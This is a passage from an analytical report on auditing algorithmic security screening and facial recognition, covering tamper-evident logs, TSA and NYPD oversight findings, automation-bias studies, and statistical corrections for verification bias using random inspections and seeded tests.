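3. It continues in this way, so that for every later entry *h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ).
4. At regular intervals, say every evening, the agency sends the latest hash to an outside body. The hash reveals nothing useful about the entries.
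5. An auditor later takes the log, calculates all the hashes again from the first entry, and compares the results with the hashes that the outside body received.

If somebody changes the March entry from "no drugs" to "drugs found" in May, the hash of that entry changes, and so does every hash after it, because each calculation includes the previous result. The hashes the auditor calculates from the altered log then no longer match the ones sent out since March. Deleting or inserting an entry has the same effect. A genuine correction has to be a new entry at the end of the log that refers to the old one.

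The outside copy is essential because someone who controls the whole log can change an entry and recalculate every later hash, leaving no visible fault in the chain. For the same reason, the chain doesn't protect entries written since the last hash went out.

Even an intact chain does not prove that the entries were true. If the officer typed "drugs found" in March when there were none, the chain preserves the false entry. Nor does it prove that the log is complete, because a flag that nobody entered leaves no gap. Brandes relies here on Zhao and colleagues' result that a record written only by the party under audit can't establish that nothing is missing.

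To test whether records are true and complete, the auditor needs records from somebody else. Airlines know how many passengers they reported, so their totals can reveal missing screening entries. Airport staff can keep their own list of examinations, which an auditor can compare with the targeting centre's outcomes. Both methods fail if the two parties collude or copy from each other. Cryptographic proofs about secret records can't establish that the original entries were true.

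### Deletion at US airports

An agency can use a chain that forbids deletion and still delete personal data, as privacy law often requires. It keeps the data outside the chain and puts inside only a hash of the data combined with a secret random number. It can later delete the data and the random number without breaking the chain, but then nobody can examine the evidence again. The airport face-matching system in the United States shows the practical effect of this loss.

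The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens US air passengers, uses machines that check an identity document and compare its photograph with a live picture of the traveller. By April 2025 it had more than 2,100 machines with face recognition. The machine normally overwrites a traveller's information when the next traveller comes through or the officer logs off, according to Biometric Update's *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access to passenger ID*. Staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, called the routine process a "nearly ideal case of data protection".

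If the two photographs are not kept, an auditor cannot look at them again to find out why the software wrongly rejected someone. A wrong acceptance is worse for the auditor, because an impostor whom the software accepts has no reason to complain.

TSA therefore allows an exception for tests. Selected machines can keep the information for 24 hours, after which the agency moves it to an encrypted drive. Researchers at DHS can keep a limited part, including face images, for up to 24 months. Nextgov's *TSA’s facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025) reports a favourable result from testing by DHS's research arm. But a checkpoint needs more than accurate face comparison. A person who puts their own photograph on a forged licence will match it, so the machine or the officer has to recognise the forgery.

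The DHS inspector general's audit covered the whole checkpoint and included covert tests of how well machines and staff detected fraudulent identification. According to the public summary, dated 15 September 2026, this part of the audit produced three findings and six recommendations, one of which TSA rejected. The details are classified or otherwise unreleased. Biometric Update's *DHS audit exposes TSA access control failures amid biometric expansion* describes a problem with TSA's ability to demonstrate that its technology and procedures work. That may be right, but the released information does not establish it, because the unreleased findings could equally concern machines that accepted forgeries or officers who ignored warnings.

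More information is public about privacy. Routine deletion generally worked, but the company servicing the machines could copy passport and licence images during repairs and upgrades without TSA's knowledge. TSA did not track the copying and could not verify that the company had deleted the images properly. In *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial*, a post for the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Cope and Ladun (2026) see massive implications for millions of passengers, but the summary does not give the number of people affected or report any misuse.

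Better records would have protected privacy in this case. A log can show when the company's technicians opened a machine and what they copied without including any photographs. The oversight board's staff had called for clearer policies, access logs and audits in 2025. Record-keeping conflicts with privacy when it means keeping the photographs themselves, or any other data that could reveal a traveller's identity.

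### Samples, pseudonyms and separate custody

One answer is to keep only a random sample. Suppose a million people a day pass through such machines and the agency keeps the photographs of one in a thousand. If the software wrongly rejects one genuine traveller in a thousand, the sample will contain about one such mistake a day, which is enough to estimate the rate within months. If one traveller in a million is an impostor whom the software accepts, the sample will contain one about every three years. As with random searches, the agency needs tests with known answers, such as the inspector general's covert tests, to measure these rare errors.

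TSA's test mode is a form of sampled retention, but the travellers who use the selected machines are not a random sample. TSA also posts signs about the data collection, which is fair to travellers but lets an impostor choose another queue. A sample is also of little use to someone who complains, because the agency has probably deleted that person's data. An agency should therefore keep a record of every flag, including the cleared ones, and sample only the people it did not flag.

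Pseudonyms reduce the harm of keeping so much data. The agency replaces the traveller's name with a code and stores the key linking the two elsewhere. An analyst can then compare scores with outcomes without knowing who anyone is, much as Canada's border agency may already test scenarios on masked data. The protection is limited because an unusual itinerary can identify a person, and a photograph of a face nearly always can. The agency could delete the photograph and keep the match score, but then nobody could check whether the two pictures showed the same person. The agency also has to keep the key for as long as somebody might need to correct the record.

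Who holds the key matters at least as much. If the targeting officers hold it, they can look people up whenever they like, and a record made for checking errors may turn into another intelligence file. Giving the key to an oversight body or a separate office makes this harder but creates another place from which data can leak. TSA's trouble with its own contractor shows the risk of leaving a custodian unsupervised. An internal office may be no safer. On 30 September 2026 the inspector general reported that TSA had given some privileged accounts inappropriate permissions and failed to disable some former employees' accounts promptly. Biometric Update notes that neither audit linked these faults to the face-matching machines.

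The agency could store the decision record of the woman with the rebooked flight under a code and leave the key with the oversight body. Analysts would see that a passenger with a late booking had been searched for drugs and had none. When she complained, the oversight body could use the key to find her record, have the booking date corrected and make sure the foreign agency received the correction. If the agency had deleted everything when it let her go, she would have had to prove that the flag ever existed.

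## When human review of a flag is more than a formality

In the invented record of the rebooked passenger, the officer wrote "No examination" at 09:12, looked at the software's flag for 40 seconds, and wrote "Examine" at 09:13. An agency would count this as a human review whether the flag pointed to something the officer had missed or the officer just deferred to the software.

### Conditions for a real review

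*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for people to oversee the algorithms governments use. Seven require "meaningful" oversight, but none defines it precisely. Together, they suggest that reviewers must be able to overrule the software, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on its output. For security flags, these requirements translate into five practical conditions.

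The reviewer needs the authority to reject a flag, and the rejection has to change what happens. Canadian officers could clear a traveller, but by then the system had already queried the US border authorities about that person.

The reviewer also needs information that the software didn't use. Someone who sees only the two photographs the software compared can do little more than repeat the comparison. In Police1's *Your agency has the technology. Can you explain how it's being used?*, Mike Ricupero, a former commander in the New York Police Department (NYPD), describes a checklist for face matches. Detectives ask whether the person lived in New York and whether they were in prison, in hospital or abroad at the time of the crime. A record showing that the person was in prison at the time can rule them out, however alike the two faces look.

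The time available to review each flag depends mostly on staffing. If ten officers each spend six hours a day on reviews and the software sends them 7,200 flags a day, they have an average of 30 seconds per flag, whatever the manual requires. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites earlier research suggesting that time pressure and complex tasks can make people rely too much on software.

British police forces have had trouble ensuring that staff are competent to use face recognition. They use "retrospective" face recognition to compare an image from an investigation, such as a still from a security camera, with stored custody photographs. The Home Office surveyed 779 users of the national police database, and nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on face recognition in the past year, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition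 helps*. About a third of officers wrongly thought that a match meets the legal requirement for evidence of identification, or were unsure. Only 13 percent of eligible users took part, so the true proportions may differ. HMICFRS, the police inspectorate, also reports in *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* that some less experienced investigators did not realise they had to corroborate a possible match. London's Metropolitan Police does not officially record how many staff complete the training for live face recognition, which scans passers-by, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*.

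Finally, the agency must not punish disagreement. An officer who clears a flagged traveller may face an inquiry if that traveller later attacks someone, while an officer who upholds a false flag usually hears nothing more about it. This makes upholding flags safer for the officer, even if no rule requires it. A form that takes one click to uphold a flag but a page of reasons to reject it also encourages officers to uphold flags. Reviewers should still be accountable, since *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* also cites evidence that social accountability reduces over-reliance. The agency can ask them for reasons whether they uphold or reject a flag.

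### Approving, monitoring and sampling

An agency that promises "human oversight" may mean any of three arrangements. One is case-by-case approval, where the agency does not act on a flag until someone approves it. Canada's airport targets work this way, because an officer has to issue each one.

Under monitoring, the system acts unless somebody stops it. If the monitor is called away, every error goes through, whereas cases that need approval would wait for the approver to return. Monitoring therefore makes sense only if the monitor has enough time to notice a mistake and can still stop or reverse the action.

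Reviewing aggregate performance means examining many past decisions together, usually a sample of them. It comes too late to help a traveller whose bags officers have already searched, but it can reveal patterns that no single file shows, such as a scenario that has never led officers to anyone they were looking for, or a reviewer who has never rejected a flag.

British police are supposed to audit 1 percent of their retrospective face-recognition records. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* gives the results for England and Wales. Two forces audited the required number and ten audited more. Seven had not appointed an auditor, two had auditors who could not access the database, and 22 sent incomplete figures or none at all. The inspectors also found a few cases in which officers had relied too heavily on a match and taken inappropriate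 action. Nobody can say how typical those cases are, because so many forces did not audit properly.

### What experiments have found

Automation bias can lead people to act on a wrong output, or to fail to act because the software raised no alert. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject software that deserves more trust.

People can die when operators defer to an automated system and when they overrule it. In 2003, failures in the tracking and identification systems of the Patriot air-defence missile contributed to two accidents in which three people died. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, blame the accidents partly on an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. When the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its crew had overruled a combat system that correctly identified the plane as civilian, according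 to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*.

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They practised five times with feedback, then judged ten more aircraft in 7 or 10 seconds each, with some features partly or wholly hidden. After most answers they received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

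Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. Participants who had identified every practice aircraft correctly changed their answers after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for those who had got them all wrong.

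But changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake, since someone who had misidentified the aircraft might be right to take the advice. The curve shows how much people relied on AI, not how often it misled them. The participants were also ordinary members of the public with no lives at stake, though Horowitz and Kahn argue that low-ranking military personnel would perform similarly on such a task.

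In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation in 3.9 percent of trials, against 9.0 percent for the public. These are percentages of all such trials, including those in which the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it, based on the statistical model, was about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public.

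Rejection of correct advice looks far more common, at 44.4 percent of trials for cadets and 45.1 percent for the public, but these figures are probably inflated. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and cadets received AI advice in about 44 percent of all rounds. At that rate, roughly 519 easier rounds would have included advice. The reported total is 516 trials, so it seems to include nearly all of those rounds, even the ones where the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. Cadets had no advice to reject in those rounds, but keeping their answer apparently counted as a rejection.

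The cadets did pay attention to whether the adviser deserved trust. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing as when testing was still under way. The comparison group changed its answers about as often in both cases.

Training may explain the cadets' results, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove it. The public sample had answered three years earlier and came from nine countries, and the statistical model adjusts for neither difference. Cadets are also not yet officers. Participants could change an answer only after receiving advice, so the experiment could not test whether people miss things when software raises no alert. That is a large omission for passenger screening, where officers may never see the file of a dangerous traveller the software did not flag.

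Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands with a task closer to office work. Participants were told that either an algorithm or a human expert had predicted a teacher's performance, and the prediction conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. In the first experiment, the 605 participants deferred to the algorithm no more than to the expert. The second, with 904 participants, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert.

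The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no special deference to the algorithm, but the ethnic pattern seen in the second experiment did not reappear. Dutch authorities had recently been through a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm used in childcare benefits, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that it had made the civil servants more alert to bias. For a security agency, the second experiment is more worrying. Officers who are properly sceptical of most flags might still accept those that fit a stereotype, and an average over all flags would not reveal this.

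Better software won't necessarily make reviewers more careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 research review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Where targets are very rare, officers may develop the opposite habit of dismissing flags. If one flag in a thousand is correct, an officer who clears every flagged file will be right 99.9 percent of the time but miss every target.

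Explanations do not reliably prevent misplaced trust in the software. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, in which the most effective designs encouraged people to question the software's output and verify it independently. Simplistic or mentally demanding explanations could make misplaced trust more likely. An officer who sees "late booking, short stay" on the screen may use it to check the booking, or may just copy it into the box for reasons.

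### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

Green draws a much harsher conclusion from earlier research of this kind. Twenty of the 41 documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, a limit an agency can avoid by having somebody approve every decision. Another 14 emphasise human discretion, but people often use discretion badly. Police in London judged live face-recognition matches correct at three times the actual rate, so at least two-thirds of the matches they believed must have been wrong. US judges overrule risk scores, but frequently to detain defendants whom the software recommended releasing, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

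His second criticism is that promising human review legitimises bad tools. A government can say that a person will catch the mistakes, and so adopt software it would otherwise struggle to defend. If people can't reliably catch them, the promise reduces scrutiny of the software without reducing its errors. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on a low-ranking reviewer instead of the officials who chose the software or the company that sold it. DHS's practice of treating some tools as having no impact on rights because a human reviews their output fits this description well.

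Green wants agencies to justify each high-stakes algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed human review works, and to obtain public approval before using it. He doesn't want to remove the reviewers and let the software decide alone.

Reviewers do sometimes catch errors. Green himself cites *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, which found that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a risk-scoring tool's mistakes. The cadets also resisted most of the wrong advice they received.

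An unreliable reviewer can still be useful. Suppose 300 of 1,000 flags are correct, and a mediocre reviewer upholds 90 percent of the correct flags and 40 percent of the false ones. That leaves 270 correct flags and 280 false ones, so the share of correct flags rises from 30 to 49 percent. The review spares 420 people a pointless search but lets 30 real cases go. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how burdensome the searches are and what those 30 people do next.

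These objections weaken the claim that human review fails, but they don't weaken the demand that an agency show what its own reviewers achieve. The claim about legitimacy is harder to test, because that would require knowing which tools governments would have rejected if they could not promise human review. Green's remedy is also hard to apply to security agencies. They can hardly publish a full justification of criteria they keep secret, so an oversight body might have to examine the evidence on the public's behalf.

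### Why a confirmation rate proves nothing by itself

The easiest evidence for an agency to produce is its confirmation rate, the share of flags that reviewers uphold. It mixes the quality of the software with the quality of the reviewers:

confirmation rate = precision × share of correct flags upheld + (1 − precision) × share of false flags upheld.

Two agencies could each receive 1,000 flags and report a confirmation rate of 97 percent:

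| | Good software, perfect reviewer | Poor software, lax reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 970 | 300 |
| False flags | 30 | 700 |
| Correct flags upheld | 970 | 300 |
| False flags upheld | 0 | 670 |
| Flags rejected | 30 | 30 |
| Confirmation rate | 97% | 97% |
| Share of upheld flags that are correct | 100% | 31% |

The lax reviewer passes 670 of 700 false flags, or about 96 percent, so review raises the share of correct flags from 30 to 31 percent. An inspector who checked only the rejected flags would miss the reviewer's errors, because all 30 rejections are correct in both agencies.

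A low confirmation rate is no more informative than a high one. Canadian officers issued targets for fewer than one in a hundred of the passengers who matched a scenario. That figure could come from careful officers working with poor scenarios or from officers who had got used to clearing people.

If an agency lowers its threshold for flagging and the number of flags doubles, the additional flags should usually be weaker, so the share that reviewers uphold should fall. If it stays at 97 percent, the reviewers may not be looking very hard.

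### How to tell the two reviewers apart

A blind second review is the most direct check on ordinary cases. Another officer receives a sample of the same files without seeing the software's result or the first officer's decision. The agency has to mix in some unflagged files to keep the review blind. A competent officer who re-examined 100 upheld flags from each agency in the table should reject almost none from the first agency and about 69 from the second.

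In practice the results would be less clear, because the second officer makes mistakes too, and two officers with the same training may make the same ones. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than their disagreement, which proves that one of them is wrong.

The agency can avoid this problem with seeded tests, in which it slips cases with known answers into the normal queue. If the planted false flags resembled real ones, the lax reviewer would approve about 96 of every 100.

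The agency can also record the reviewer's judgement before showing him the flag, as in the invented record at the start of this section. If the lax reviewer at first saw no reason to search most of the 670 people wrongly flagged, but changed his mind after seeing the flags, then his own judgement was fairly good and he erred by deferring to the flags. If he wanted to search them from the start, he needs better training or information, and hiding the flags for longer would not help.

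An officer who changes their answer after seeing a flag isn't necessarily deferring to the software, because the flag may contain real information. Horowitz and Kahn could tell good changes from bad ones only because they knew what each aircraft was. An agency needs outcomes, a second review or planted cases with known answers to do the same. Officers who have recorded an early judgement may also be reluctant to abandon it when the software is right.

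### Face searches in New York

The NYPD's Facial Identification Section conducted about 26,000 face-recognition analyses in 2025. The department requires a colleague to review any possible match and a supervisor to approve it before an investigator receives it. Biometric Update reports that the city's police watchdog found gaps in both checks when it examined the department's records.

In the Intelligence Division, about 33 percent of the searches recorded in 2024 and 2025 were marked as not reviewed by a supervisor. That figure doesn't cover the 26,000 analyses, which a different unit carried out. Officers didn't necessarily break the rules in the unreviewed searches, because the watchdog found the written requirements ambiguous, and a search that produces no candidate may leave a supervisor with nothing to approve. The watchdog recommended that supervisors consistently approve potential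 matches.

Units also failed to document their peer reviews, so the watchdog could not easily verify that the reviews had happened. Even a complete set of signatures would not prove that the reviewers had checked the work. To judge the quality of the reviews, an auditor would need to know how often reviewers disagreed with the first examiner, and whether they already knew which candidate that examiner preferred.

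The reviewer also needs the original photograph. The watchdog found that the department's software had editing tools beyond those its policy permits, including a paintbrush, and officials acknowledged that some former investigators had edited images extensively. A reviewer who sees only the edited face may correctly confirm that it resembles the candidate, even if the person in the original does not. A city law passed in 2025 requires the department to keep both versions and record the changes.

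The investigation followed a complaint by the Legal Aid Society (2025) that described a public lewdness case. According to the complaint, the Facial Identification Section found no match for a suspect in a surveillance video. A few hours later, the detective recorded a possible match from a unit in the Intelligence Division, and it led to a wrongful arrest. This is one party's account, but if it is accurate, the department had something close to a second opinion and did not use it. A "no match" from one unit doesn't prove another unit's match wrong, particularly if they searched different photographs, but it was a good reason to look for other evidence before arresting anyone.

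The watchdog also warned that separate record systems could lead to duplicate searches and conflicting results. The department says it has since consolidated the Intelligence Division's searches in one centre and moved requests into a central case-management system. It also revised its published policy, NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026), on 4 February 2026, so the 2024 and 2025 figures don't describe practice under the current version. Ricupero maintains that detectives use the technology correctly, with safeguards and audit trails. He may be right about most cases, but the watchdog found the audit trail for peer reviews inadequate.

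### The dispute over Israeli targeting

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call published accounts by unnamed Israeli intelligence officers of a system called Lavender. The officers said it had flagged tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. One said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising an air strike, mainly to check that the person was male.

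The Israeli military rejected this account. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts had to verify independently that each target met the legal criteria.

In a footnote based on later reporting by The Washington Post, Kahn and colleagues call the early accounts of reviews lasting only seconds "likely incorrect". In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. They did not investigate this themselves, so the footnote doesn't settle whether the early accounts were accurate.

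The two explanations call for different remedies. If analysts rushed, more time and better information might have prevented mistakes. If commanders had agreed to accept 80 percent confidence (an invented figure), an analyst could spend an hour on each file, apply the rule, and still approve strikes on the wrong person about one time in five. Preventing those deaths would require a stricter rule.

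An investigator could not tell from a log of review times which account is correct, because twenty seconds might be the entire review or a final check after hours of work by other analysts. The investigator would need to see what evidence each analyst consulted, what level of confidence the rules required, how often analysts rejected a recommendation, and what the military later learned about the people it had struck.

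## How to estimate error rates when outcomes are missing

An agency that investigates everyone it acts against can count its false positives, but it learns almost nothing about the people it left alone. Canada's border agency, for example, had no record of random examinations to compare its targets with. Doctors have a similar problem because they rarely perform an invasive test on a patient who seems healthy. Statisticians have developed ways to estimate error rates from a limited number of checks, and these methods also work for an agency's flags if it properly chooses which cases to check.

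### Verification bias and selective labels

Verification bias is the distortion of accuracy estimates when people check outcomes mainly for flagged cases. Arifin and Yusof (2022), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, explain how it arises in medicine. Patients are likely to get a definitive test only if a simple test was positive. If researchers count only the patients who had both tests, they leave out most of the people whose disease the simple test missed, so that test seems to catch nearly everyone with the disease. Begg and Greenes proposed the first correction in 1983.

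Machine-learning researchers call a closely related problem selective labels, which Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised in 2017. A label is the known outcome of a case, used to train or test a model. Labels are selective when an earlier decision determines which cases have one. A border agency knows whether a traveller carried drugs only if an officer chose to search them, so a model trained on search results learns about the people officers find suspicious.

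Such a model can do worse than guessing on everyone else. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models on heart traces (ECGs) from emergency patients whose arteries doctors had examined with a catheter. They measured how often each model gave a higher score to a patient who had the outcome than to one who didn't. Guessing would do this 50 percent of the time. The models did it 74 to 77 percent of the time among the catheterised patients but only 38 to 48 percent among patients who had no such test. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers had to use a different outcome for untested patients, serious heart trouble within 30 days.

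Their explanation is that doctors test a patient with a normal-looking ECG only if something else worries them, such as the symptoms or a blood test. Among tested patients, a normal-looking ECG therefore often goes with disease, and the model learns to treat it as a warning sign. The same could happen at a border. If officers search passengers with low risk scores only when a dog reacts to their bags, many of those searches will find drugs, and a model trained on the results may give ordinary bookings high risk scores.

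Selection can also make software look less accurate than it is. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen, 2022) simulates the use of models that warn doctors not to order laboratory tests with predictable results. When doctors follow the warnings, only the hard cases produce results that can be used to judge the model. On those cases, the models appeared up to 20 percent worse than they were, which might lead a hospital to abandon a useful tool.

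### A correction for the people nobody checked

Suppose 1,000,000 travellers pass through a system that flags 10,000 of them for drugs. Officers search everyone it flags and find drugs on 200. They also search 10,000 randomly chosen travellers from the other 990,000 and find drugs on 2.

| | Searched, drugs found | Searched, nothing found | Not searched | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 9,800 | 0 | 10,000 |
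| Not flagged | 2 | 9,998 | 980,000 | 990,000 |

Officers searched every flagged traveller but only a random sample of about one in a hundred of the others, so each smuggler they found in the random sample stands for 99 in the whole unflagged group. An analyst who pools all the searches without weighting them will count 202 smugglers, 200 of whom the system flagged, and report a sensitivity of 99 percent, which is too high.

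The correction by Begg and Greenes takes this into account:

sensitivity = [*n*₁ × *s*₁ ÷ (*s*₁ + *r*₁)] ÷ [*n*₁ × *s*₁ ÷ (*s*₁ + *r*₁) + *n*₀ × *s*₀ ÷ (*s*₀ + *r*₀)]

- *n*₁ is the number of people the system flagged, and *n*₀ the number it didn't flag.
- *s*₁ is the number of flagged people whom somebody checked and found to be true cases, and *r*₁ the number whom somebody checked and found not to be.
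- *s*₀ and *r*₀ are the same two numbers for people the system did not flag.

The first bracket estimates how many smugglers the system flagged, which is 10,000 × 200 ÷ 10,000, or 200. The second estimates how many it missed, which is 990,000 × 2 ÷ 10,000, or 198. Sensitivity is therefore 200 ÷ (200 + 198), or about 50 percent. The system misses roughly half of the smugglers, compared with one in a hundred under the naive estimate.

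Pooling distorts specificity in the other direction. Of the 19,798 searched people who had no drugs, the system had flagged 9,800, so it seems to leave only about half of harmless travellers unflagged. The corrected figure is 99 percent. Precision is 2 percent with or without the correction, because it depends only on the flagged travellers, all of whom officers searched.

The formula assumes that the people checked within each group are typical of that group, apart from differences the agency has recorded and can adjust for. Choosing people at random ensures this, but letting officers choose them does not. Arifin and Yusof analyze data on 2,688 patients who had a heart scan, only 471 of whom had the definitive examination. Among those 471, the scan's sensitivity was 97.5 percent. The Begg and Greenes correction reduced it to 81.9 percent. Another method, which allows for the fact that doctors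 may have chosen patients partly because of the disease itself, gave 71.2 percent. Which estimate is better depends on why the doctors chose those patients, a question an agency avoids if it selects people at random.

### How much can two smugglers tell?

The estimate of 50 percent is based on only two smugglers found among 10,000 unflagged travellers. Officers who searched another 10,000 might easily have found none, or five. The 95 percent interval, which contains the rates reasonably compatible with finding two, runs from about 0.24 to 7.2 smugglers per 10,000 unflagged travellers. At the lower limit, officers would find two or more smugglers in only 2.5 percent of such searches, and at the upper limit they would find two or fewer just as rarely. The system could therefore have missed between 24 and 715 smugglers, and its sensitivity could be anywhere from 22 to 89 percent.

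Simpler formulas are unreliable with so few finds. The formula Arifin and Yusof give for this correction produces an interval of 15 to 85 percent. A different approximation, used by Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026) in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, gives 20 to 80 percent. Neither interval is badly misleading, but a computer can do the exact calculation just as easily.

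Tang and colleagues recommend the design used in the example, in which reviewers check every flagged case and a random sample of the rest. They also give a formula for choosing the sample size in advance. By this formula, narrowing the uncertainty in the example to about 10 percentage points either way would take roughly 107,000 random searches, which should find about 21 smugglers. They applied the design to software that detects the return of breast cancer in 3,336 patients, with samples of only 125 to 175 unflagged records. Such small samples can be enough because the cancer returns in a far larger share of patients than the one in 2,500 travellers who is a smuggler.

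If the random searches find no smugglers, the agency can still estimate an upper bound on the rate of smuggling among unflagged travellers. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no smugglers in *n* random searches is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*, so an agency that finds none can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 3 ÷ *n*. With 10,000 searches, the upper bound is 3 in 10,000, or 297 missed smugglers among 990,000 travellers. If the system had flagged 200 smugglers, its sensitivity would be at least 40 percent. An agency that reported "no errors found" after 100 searches could rule out only rates above about 3 percent, which would mean nearly 30,000 missed smugglers.

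Tang and colleagues also suggest using a pilot sample to decide which groups to sample more heavily. In their simulations, this improved the estimates when missed cases were concentrated among people with particular risk scores, and made little difference when the scores were uninformative. A border agency would most obviously search more travellers just below the threshold. If 90,000 unflagged travellers have scores in that range, and 5,000 random searches there find 10 smugglers, the agency can estimate fairly well that about 180 got through. But if another 5,000 searches among the remaining 900,000 travellers find no smugglers, the upper bound for that group is still 540. The agency would know that its threshold is too high, but not how many smugglers have scores well below it.

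### Random inspections at the US border

US agencies have used this method on travellers. GAO's *Random Inspection Programs* (2001) describes two schemes, one run by the customs service and the other by the immigration service. Inspectors were to choose travellers at random and examine them intensively. By combining the results with those of targeted inspections, each agency could estimate what share of all violations it caught, which is the sensitivity of its whole inspection process.

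The plan was sound, but GAO found that inspectors sometimes departed from the rules for selecting travellers or inspected them less thoroughly than the minimum standard required, so the results might not reliably reflect how many travellers broke the law. Poor selection can make an estimate too high or too low. An inspector who replaces a randomly chosen family with a nervous-looking man will probably find more violations than in a random sample, while one who waves through anybody in a hurry may find fewer.

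Searches that miss drugs distort the estimate of sensitivity only if officers miss a larger share in one group than in the other. If the officers in the example find drugs on only 60 percent of the smugglers they search, the estimated number of flagged smugglers rises from 200 to 333 and the number of unflagged ones from 198 to 330. Sensitivity stays at 50 percent because both numbers grow in the same proportion. But officers may search flagged travellers more thoroughly because they suspect them. If they find drugs on 90 percent of the flagged smugglers they search and 45 percent of the randomly chosen ones, there were about 222 flagged smugglers and 440 unflagged ones, and sensitivity is 34 percent. Officers should therefore not know whether the traveller they are searching was flagged or chosen at random.

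False finds distort the estimate more when true finds are rare. If a drug test gives a false positive for one innocent traveller in 10,000, it will produce about one false find in the 10,000 random searches, where the agency has only two finds in total. Removing one of those two raises the estimated sensitivity from 50 to about 67 percent, while removing one false find from the 200 among flagged travellers would hardly change it. The agency should therefore confirm every find in the random sample with a second, better test.

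US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which took over border inspections, later used a similar measure for private vehicles. In 2019 GAO described this "interception rate" as the percentage of the projected total of major violations that CBP catches. By then GAO was criticizing the target, which CBP had set below the rate it was already reporting for fiscal years 2015 to 2018. An agency that has already exceeded its target has little reason to look into the violations it misses.

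### Seeded tests

Airport X-ray screening has a well-established method of planting cases with known answers, called threat image projection. The software occasionally adds the image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. If the screener notices it and presses a button, the software displays a message that it was a test. The software also alerts the screener after a miss, and it records both hits and misses.

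Real threats are rare, but testers can choose how many fake ones (seeds) to plant. If screeners spot 170 of 200 seeds, their detection rate is 85 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 80 to 90 percent. A single screener who spots 17 of 20 has the same rate, but the interval runs from 62 to 97 percent. If managers rank individual screeners on a month of results, the differences may therefore be mostly due to chance.

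How often test threats are planted affects how well people search. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in a simulated baggage-screening task. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when one image in a hundred did. Regular false threats may therefore keep screeners alert, but the measured detection rate applies only while the tests continue. An agency that tests intensively for a month and then stops will probably overestimate how many real threats its staff find during the rest of the year.

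The images have to resemble real threats. Screeners may learn to recognise pictures from a small library or the odd edges of an inserted image. Even with perfect images, the test measures only whether screeners recognise a threat on a screen. It doesn't cover weapons the machine can't show clearly or bags that never go through it.

An agency could test passenger screening by inserting invented travellers into the data before the software runs. A file placed directly in an officer's queue would test only the officer. If officials invent a smuggler who books late and pays cash because their rules look for those traits, the system will pass the test easily. An outside team that knows real smuggling cases but not the rules should therefore design at least some of the invented travellers.

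Covert tests with people and objects, like the inspector general's tests with fraudulent identification at US airports, examine more of the process. They are expensive, so agencies run few of them. GAO's *Border Security*, a public version of a restricted 2007 report, describes tests at eight small land crossings, while the United States had 326 ports of entry of all kinds. Those tests could reveal a weakness at the eight crossings but could not establish a national error rate.

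Agencies can also fail to learn from covert test results. FreightWaves' *GAO critical of “outdated” inspection practices at U.S. ports* reports that the 2019 GAO review recommended that CBP adopt a policy of regularly analysing its covert test findings as a whole. Otherwise, managers at ten crossings could each discipline an officer for accepting the same kind of forgery without anyone noticing that the training was at fault.

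### Errors that two reviewers both missed

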